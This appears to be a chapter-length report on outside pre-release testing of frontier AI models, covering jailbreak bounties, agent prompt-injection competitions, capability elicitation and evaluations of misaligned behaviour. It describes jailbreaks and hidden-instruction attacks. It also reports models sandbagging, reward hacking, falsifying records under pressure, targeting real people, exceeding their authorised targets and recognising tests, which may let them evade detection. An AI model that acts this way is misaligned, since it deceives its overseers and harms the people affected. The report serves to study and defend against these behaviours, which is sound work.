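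Anthropic broke this pattern in September 2026, when it left AISI out of the testing of Claude Mythos 5.1. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). METR, a private American organisation, had ten business days with the same model.

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

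Almost all the stated reasons came from the government. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment. The closest either company came to an explanation was Anthropic's statement, in its launch announcement for Mythos 5.1, that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

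The administration's reasoning justifies a short delay in giving AISI access. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, a government may well want to repair its own systems before anyone else tries the model. But this doesn't justify a public launch before AISI has had a chance to test the model, since the launch makes it available to far less friendly users.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times carried the news the next day (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). According to the Telegraph's account, as relayed by Butcher in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind resumed after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. Butcher calls the original instruction an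 order, but most reports call it a request.

AISI then tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. The model's system card has a section on these tests, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. If access resumed the day after the Telegraph's report, the institute had at most 20 business days before the launch. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) again drew on the institute's pre-deployment testing.

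The US government changed its position in October, but the institute gained no power to demand a model, and the companies made no public promise to keep sharing models. A developer that plans to rely on a foreign institute's tests should arrange for a second tester to examine the same question, in case the institute loses access again a few weeks before launch.

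## Attacking the safeguards and scoring the results

Once outside testers have access to a model with its safeguards on, they and the developer have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. The testers then attack, someone grades the results, the developer fixes what failed, and the testers try again. Anthropic has published unusually full details of one such test, which makes it a good example of each step.

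The test concerned Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models. The filters are also language models, and Anthropic trains them using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter reads the user's request, another reads the answer as the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange.

### Rules of engagement

The rules specify which version of the system the testers will attack, what they have to get out of it, what they may not do, and who may learn their findings. In tests about weapons, testers usually look for a universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in the 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that this is because the harmful projects they worry about take many exchanges with the model, so a single lapse is not enough.

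*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose questions whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves and told participants how the filters worked. It offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak unlocked. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement.

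The rules should also cover harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would pass any attack test. The filters in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so their resistance to attack is weak evidence about how filters that customers would tolerate would perform. Results also depend on the choice of questions. Attackers got past the filters on the easiest of the ten questions in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four, so a different set could have made the same filters look much better or worse.

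### Counting the attempts

Testers need to log their failures as well as their successes, because calculating a success rate requires both. The number of people invited is a poor measure of effort. Only 183 of the 405 people invited met Anthropic's definition of active, which required at least 15 requests and at least three blocks by the filters.

Anthropic's headline figure for participants' effort, more than 3,000 hours over two months, is cautious. The company's central estimate, based on usage logs and self-reports, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues warn that the self-reports may have inflated these estimates.

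### Grading what comes out

An attack can get past the filters and still produce nothing useful. To measure how useful the attackers' answers were, Anthropic had a helpful-only model answer the ten questions, made a list of key points from its answers, and had another model count how many of those points each attacker obtained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the helpful-only model's average.

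None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter rule, which required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The same findings can look serious or minor depending on the threshold the company chooses, which is a good reason to choose it before the attacks begin.

Attackers who are paid by score will exploit the grader if that is easier than beating the filters. The most successful participants in the bounty mostly did this, collecting points for long-winded answers or for answers to watered-down versions of the questions. Sharma and colleagues believe the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these answers were. A human expert should therefore read any answer that could change the verdict.

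Some jailbreaks also make the model less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one jailbreak and to 49% with another. A novice would struggle to tell which parts of such answers were wrong, so a severity grade should reflect accuracy as well as compliance.

Overestimating or underestimating severity can be harmful. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

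### Repair and retest

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI promises to "reproduce, mitigate and retest" each reported jailbreak. Reproducing a jailbreak shows whether the testers were just lucky and which part of the system failed. In Anthropic's bounty, a programming error let the model send up to 128 more tokens after a filter had flagged the answer, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic would have missed this error if it had tested the filters separately from the product around them.

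A retest needs new attacks as well as the old ones, because a repair may block only the exact wording that the testers reported. It also needs harmless requests, to check whether the repair made the filters too strict.

Anthropic's next filters were far less strict, raising refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. They still cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025, the company invited the public to spend a week attacking a model protected by Constitutional Classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons.

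Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the challenge attracted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

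Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses. The grader was imperfect and refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

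The bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in two months, and the public found one in a week. The questions and prizes had also changed, so this doesn't show that the public was better at attacking. It does raise the question of how much anyone should conclude from few or no successful attacks.

### What persistence does to a small rate

Attackers can usually try more than once, so their success rate per attempt matters less than how likely they are to succeed at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is:

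1 − (1 − p)^k

With a rate of 0.5% per attempt and 200 attempts, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

A rate of 0.5% is realistic, since Sharma and colleagues measured it when they ran a sample of prompts from the bounty against a model with both filters. But it makes the filters look more effective than they are, because only about 16% of the same prompts succeeded against a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards to defeat. Participants had often changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the required details. The 0.5% should therefore be compared with 16% rather than 100%.

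Real attempts are rarely independent. Some requests are much easier to unlock than others, so the formula overestimates the attacker's success. Suppose that one of ten requests has a 5% chance of being unlocked at each attempt and the other nine can't be unlocked. The average rate is again 0.5%, but after 200 attempts at each request the attacker will almost certainly have unlocked only the weak one, for a success rate of 10%.

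Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker whose chance of success starts at 0.5% per attempt and doubles after every 50 attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding within 200. After finding a universal jailbreak, the attacker may succeed nearly every time. In Anthropic's public challenge, one universal jailbreak in 300,000 exchanges, a negligible rate, was enough to get all eight questions answered.

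Figures that VentureBeat reports for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far the formula can miss:

| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63.0% |

The reported rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some targets were much harder than others. It still grows by a factor of 13, which a reader who saw only the 4.7% would not know. Testers should measure success within 10 or 100 attempts directly instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate. They should also state whether the attacker could learn between attempts and whether the company would normally have banned the account long before the hundredth attempt.

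### When nobody succeeds

Even if every trial in a test fails, the true success rate may be above zero. The rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 3/n when n independent trials all fail and n is large. The exact bound is the p for which (1 − p)^n equals 5%. Any higher rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time.

For 3,000 expert hours without a universal jailbreak, the rule gives 3/3,000, or one jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, ten attackers working 100 hours each would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic's bounty result can't rule this out, but it does rule out, with reasonable confidence, that similar people would typically find one within a few days of work.

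Even this is generous, because one person's hours are not independent. Someone who has spent 20 hours on a hopeless approach may well spend the next hour on it too. If each of the 183 active participants counts as one trial, the upper bound is 3/183, so up to about one in 60 similar people might succeed with a similar amount of time.

The rule also applies only to attackers like those in the test. Cunningham and colleagues tested a later version of the filters in a bounty, where participants sent 569,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the bounty then found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Nobody could have calculated that from the bounty's results, because its participants were not a sample of these experts.

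Results based on few successes also call for caution. In an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk flaw in the newest filters that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and it took 30 hours to find. The paper defined a high-risk flaw as a jailbreak that answered more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The discovery rate was 0.005 flaws per thousand attempts, the lowest of four systems, compared with 0.019 for the oldest. One more discovery would have doubled the rate to 0.010, slightly worse than both intermediate versions. Even if the newest filters were no better than the oldest, testers would have roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one flaw in that many attempts. The newest filters are probably better than the oldest, but this test can't show that they are more robust than the intermediate versions.

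### The agent competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a much larger test with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It was a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take actions for a user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. In 44 realistic scenarios with simulated tools, participants tried to make the agents break their rules, for example by leaking another person's medical records. The participants didn't know which of 22 models they were attacking.

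Automated judges assessed each attempt first, and participants could appeal to human experts from AISI. Prizes worth $171,800 rewarded speed, quantity and being first to break a model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants broke every model on every type of target behaviour.

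The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a success rate of 3.4%, but the paper reports an average of 12.7%. This is probably because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but comparing the 12.7% with another test's rate per attempt would be badly misleading.

The average also combines kinds of attack with very different success rates. Participants succeeded 5.7% of the time when they wrote to the agent directly, and 27.1% of the time when they hid instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or an email. A chatbot that never reads outside material is much less exposed to hidden instructions, so a company needs the figure that matches its product.

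Gray Swan and AISI then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attempt per target behaviour, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100% for most models. These rates apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, and a beginner would succeed much less often. The rates are more relevant to a company when weaknesses in its competitors' models have become known, because attacks that beat the most robust models tended to work on the others too.

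The competition is a better basis for comparing the models than separate company reports because they faced the same scenarios and the same pool of attackers. But OpenAI's o3 joined late, when participants had already had weeks of practice, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

### Hours to the first universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. For a company, this time is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do than a success rate is. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, but that the time they needed varied greatly.

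| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| One model, other misuse compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model that anyone can download compared with a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The report also found a roughly tenfold difference between two recent models from different companies. More capable models were not noticeably more robust. AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort the companies put into their defences. A company may defend one area well and neglect another, so a launch announcement that cites only the hours for biology gives little reassurance about cyberattacks.

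The improvement from ten minutes to seven hours is real but hard to interpret. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour attack required a new method. If the developer of the older model had patched that weakness, breaking its safeguards might have taken far longer. Each time also comes from very few experts, whose luck and skill affect the result. The times exclude the years these experts spent learning and the tools they had built before the test. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but a novice who obtains a finished jailbreak doesn't have to develop one.

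AISI's most recent published jailbreak time comes from its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration, so there is no outside measurement of how long the new safeguards would last. The six-hour result doesn't show that defences have got worse since the seven-hour result, because the earlier test concerned biology.

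### Why Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates can't be compared directly

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 come from persistent attackers who could try up to 200 times, while the 5% success rate for malicious code on OpenAI's earlier o1 model is based on single attempts. That 5% isn't directly comparable with the 4.7% reported for Opus 4.5, because the attackers, their goals and the definition of success were all different. VentureBeat also attributes the 4.7% to coding in one place and to Gray Swan's benchmark in another. Even for Opus 4.5 alone, a single rate is not an adequate summary, because the reported rate was 0% after 200 attempts in tests where the model operated a computer.

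OpenAI has since moved beyond single attempts. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) plots the "worst-case defender success rate" against the attacker's budget. Higher numbers are better on this measure, unlike Anthropic's, where they mean that more attacks succeeded. Subtracting either company's figure from 100% doesn't make the two comparable, because OpenAI reports the worst case and uses attack strategies from its own internal red teaming. OpenAI describes the results as "directional rather than definitive".

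The largest difference may be in what the testers attack. OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 targets the model without the full set of safeguards that customers' requests pass through, while Anthropic's bounties targeted a model with its filters on. This choice can greatly change the results. When OpenAI ran a set of difficult biology prompts on GPT-5.5 Instant, the model alone avoided a harmful answer 48% of the time, compared with 92% when its automated monitors were included. Both figures are useful, but only the second describes the product. The first measures what happens if the monitors fail.

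Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test data change, so readers generally shouldn't compare the content-safety scores in a new system card with those in older ones.

A fairer comparison needs an outsider who attacks several models under the same conditions. The research organisation FAR.AI did this for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimating what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The search went no further than that amount, so the true cost could be slightly or much higher. Money is a helpful unit because it covers both labour and computing, though the estimate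 still depends on which attacks the tester knows.

### Human and automated attackers

Automated red teaming uses software, often another language model, to write and try attacks. It can make far more attempts than people can, so it is well suited to finding rare failures, measuring whether attacks succeed within many attempts, and repeating old attacks after every repair. But OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. To address this, OpenAI trained an attacking model with rewards for attacks that both succeeded and differed from earlier ones.

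OpenAI has since used automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It ran them for more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips before releasing GPT-5.6, and planned to continue after the launch. That total reflects a serious effort, but it isn't comparable to the 3,000 human hours in Anthropic's bounty, because an automated search may spend most of its time on variations of one idea. The search also depends on its grader, and software rewarded for high scores may learn to fool the grader faster than the bounty's participants did.

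People are better than automated tools at noticing problems nobody told them to look for. They can change strategy after a strange answer, draw on knowledge of their own field, or realise that a fault lies in the surrounding software. But they are slow and expensive, they get tired, and they rarely repeat an attack often enough to give a reliable success rate. OpenAI also points out that judging an answer takes more expertise as models improve, a problem that more automated attempts won't solve.

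The most effective attackers combine human expertise with automated tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, when a model refused to answer AISI's red team, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of prompts until the model complied. The experts who defeated Anthropic's filters, which had withstood its bounty, also used automated tools. A company with a limited budget would do well to run automated attacks first and fix the flaws they find, so that its outside experts don't spend their few days on flaws a program could have found.

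## Testing for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour

Outside testers also measure a model's underlying abilities, because safeguards matter more when the model could do more without them. A capability test sets the model a task, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure or breaking into a simulated computer network. A model that completes the task without cheating has the ability, but a failure shows only that the testers couldn't get it to succeed with the tools, time and money they had.

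Developers usually want to show that a model can't do something, but a model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI calls its capability results a "lower bound", because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities the tests missed. Much of the work in a good capability test therefore goes into ruling out those other reasons.

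### Why a capable model may fail

Elicitation is often weak because of the harness, the set of tools, prompts, memory and other software through which a model works on a task. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in long simulated cyberattacks when its harness condensed earlier work so that the model didn't lose track of it.

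The developer's own harness isn't always the best one. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own harness, but less than an hour with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The task sets differed slightly, and METR suspects that Codex suits other kinds of work. Still, a tester who had relied on Codex alone would have badly underestimated the model.

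The token budget can affect results as much as the harness. In simulated network attacks run by AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. That result measures performance at a given budget and is weak evidence of the model's limit. METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is closer to a limit, at least for that harness, because the model gained little beyond the first 5 million tokens of a 32-million-token budget.

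OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many attackers could afford.

Testers may also mistake a refusal for inability, or set a task that nobody could complete. METR read failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Removing them raised the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's time horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

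A model might also fail a test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by letting it learn that high scores might block its release or lead to training that removed the ability. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly, but its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these runs and 0% of the comparison runs. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in this test, but weaker evidence of how it would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested.

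Successes also need checking, because a model may have seen the answers in training or exploited a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking). METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

### The outside assessments of GPT-5

More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5 for OpenAI in 2025. They spent much of that time attacking the model's safeguards, but several specialist organisations examined its abilities.

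SecureBio tested both GPT-5 with its safeguards and a helpful-only version. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. For comparison, human experts answered test questions chosen to match their own specialities.

| SecureBio's test | GPT-5 with safeguards | Helpful-only GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 37.7% | 22.6% |
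| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 48.2% | 32.4% |
| Longer tasks, some using tools | Refused every request | About as good as helpful-only o3 | Mostly well below the model where compared |

The last row shows why testers need both versions. With only the safeguarded model, they would have recorded nothing but refusals on the tasks closest to real work. Surprisingly, the helpful-only model did worse on two of the three question sets in the other rows. Refusals can't explain this, since they were rare or absent on those questions. The training that removed the refusals may have reduced the model's ability, or the gap may be due to the two versions being saved 13 days apart. Testers shouldn't assume that a helpful-only model shows the upper limit of what a model can do.

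Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, tested GPT-5's cyberattack skills. *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* combines success rates with a qualitative assessment of the model's work. With 50 turns per attempt, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. The failures on hard challenges are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a model able to solve half of all such challenges would still fail all of four randomly chosen ones about 6% of the time.

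METR measured GPT-5's time horizon. It has people complete software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If a task takes a person time t, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

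GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes (95% interval: 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes), up from 1 hour 30 minutes for its predecessor, o3. These times are how long the tasks take a person, and the model may work much faster. GPT-5 can also fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones. METR put the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time at about 26 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would still complete about a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours, which is a high success rate for a dangerous task that an attacker can try repeatedly.

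METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead its developers about its abilities, or copy itself and survive on its own. It had found at least seven tasks on which the model never succeeded and was confident these failures were genuine. It also used an automated monitor to check the written reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear sandbagging, though in one run GPT-5 correctly recognised METR's test.

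These conclusions relied partly on OpenAI's assurances to METR, such as that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR added that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed, because GPT-5 could have caused these kinds of harm before its release, through theft or use inside OpenAI.

### What newer models have changed

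By 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test frontier models. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

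METR now uses fewer tests and more information from the developer. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results, based mainly on one programming contest and what Anthropic told it. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, and stated that it was assessing neither the model's alignment nor compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

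In biology, evaluators have moved from asking whether a model can help novices to asking whether it can replace experts. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic accepted that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but judged, "with some uncertainty", that it couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. The second judgement is harder to test, because few people can tell whether an original plan would work.

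Anthropic's trial of Mythos 5.2 illustrates the difficulty. Teams used the model on demanding scientific projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria, according to system card passages quoted by Mowshowitz. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so better tools might have raised the scores. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

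Test results also depend on the model's settings. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort and safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest settings. Testing at maximum effort gives a better idea of the model's limits, while the lowest settings reflect most everyday use. But safety results at those settings are weak evidence of how the model behaves when it reasons for a long time.

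### What a report should state

OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is a useful checklist for anyone reading an outside evaluation.

| The report should state | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|
| The claim under test: a capability, the strength of safeguards, or a comparison between models | Whether the test was designed for the conclusion |
| The kinds of task | Which skills or failures the test measures |
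| The model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Whether the results apply to the released product |
| The budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost | Whether a determined attacker could spend more |
| How the testers drew out the model's abilities | How much a failure means |
| Checks for refusals, reward hacking, leaked answers, sandbagging and evaluation awareness | Whether the score reflects the ability |

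OpenAI, whose models are being tested, wrote this guidance. The company deserves credit for demanding strong elicitation, which tends to make its models look more dangerous. But the list omits who paid the testers and whether the developer could edit their report, and it allows exceptions for security and confidentiality. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models in Codex at a minimum, which is reasonable as long as they try other harnesses too.

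Many companies published much less than this in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers and found that five mentioned no tests of whether their models could carry out AI research on their own. Meta reported testing whether Llama 4 could help with weapons but disclosed no methods.

OpenAI's guidance expressly leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, where the problem is what a model chooses to do.

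### Looking for misaligned behaviour

Apollo Research, which advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, puts models in situations where deception would help them reach a goal. It tested GPT-5 on more than 4,600 samples in over 180 simulated environments. The model acted deceptively in about 4% of the samples, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.

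These rates depend heavily on the scenario. In one test, GPT-5 was under pressure to falsify records to keep a business operating. It did so 3.4% of the time when given a mild goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, and 20.7% of the time when the instructions called the goal its only measure of success. Apollo designed these situations to provoke deception, so neither figure estimates how often GPT-5 deceives ordinary users. The figures are better for comparing models and finding what triggers the behaviour.

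AISI studies whether models stay within the limits they are given and whether a monitor would catch them if they didn't. Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people during AISI's tests in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

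Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do serious damage. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because a model that behaves well only when watched would behave the same way.

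### Why a clean result may mean little

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic discloses little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. If a model is careful only during tests, the results understate how dangerous it is. They may overstate the danger if the model acts recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

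Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test, the rule of three puts its rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 900 of those runs, only 100 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper bound for such situations rises to about 3%. The bound would be higher still if the model also suspected a test in some of those 100 runs without writing it down.

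A large improvement can therefore be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The improvement could be due to better training or to the model being better at recognising tests.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it might be more concerned if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring in one respect because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. METR wrote that telling real improvement from better evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't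 provide.

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

### One set of runs, two conclusions

Competent teams can disagree even about a capability score. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. For instance, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer.

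The time horizon estimated from these runs depends on how evaluators score cheating. METR normally counts every cheat as a failure, because the model didn't do the work the task was meant to measure. This gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. A team that counted cheats as successes, reasoning that an attacker wouldn't care how the model got the result, would get more than 270 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts wouldn't settle the matter, since that gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

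METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks.

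## Turning findings into a release decision

When testing ends, a company has a list of jailbreaks, some uncertain scores and often only days until launch. Outside testers can advise on what to do next, but at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company makes the release decision.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend approving the launch, running further tests or strengthening protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) states that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel led by the computer scientist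 Zico Kolter that covers risks ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to release a model. Before a launch, they had to share their decision and any outside feedback with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 left the decision to an internal governance body. If a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, this body had to judge the model's safety case adequate before the public could use it.

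None of these arrangements gives outside testers a veto. That is reasonable, because a tester who has spent a week testing the model on biology can't judge the whole release, and a company that feared a veto might choose more lenient testers. A company could still promise to respond in writing to every serious outside finding before launch. This would take little work and leave a record of who overruled whom.

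The form in which findings arrive also matters. Before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group relied on an internal report about the safeguards. The public summary is in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). An internal report is a sensible way to combine a lot of evidence, but a tester's caveats can easily get lost in it. Whoever commissions tests should make sure that the testers' own report reaches the people who decide.

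OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, commits the company to writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Outside experts contribute to this written justification only "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI could complete it without them.

### The possible responses

| Response | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
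|---|---|---|
| Repair and retest | The flaw is specific and the company can reproduce it | The repair may stop only the attack that testers reported |
| Add another safeguard | One layer of protection has failed and another could catch the same misuse | The layers may share a weakness, and each one blocks some harmless requests |
| Restrict users | An ability is valuable to some people and dangerous in the hands of others | Vetting can fail, and attackers can steal accounts |
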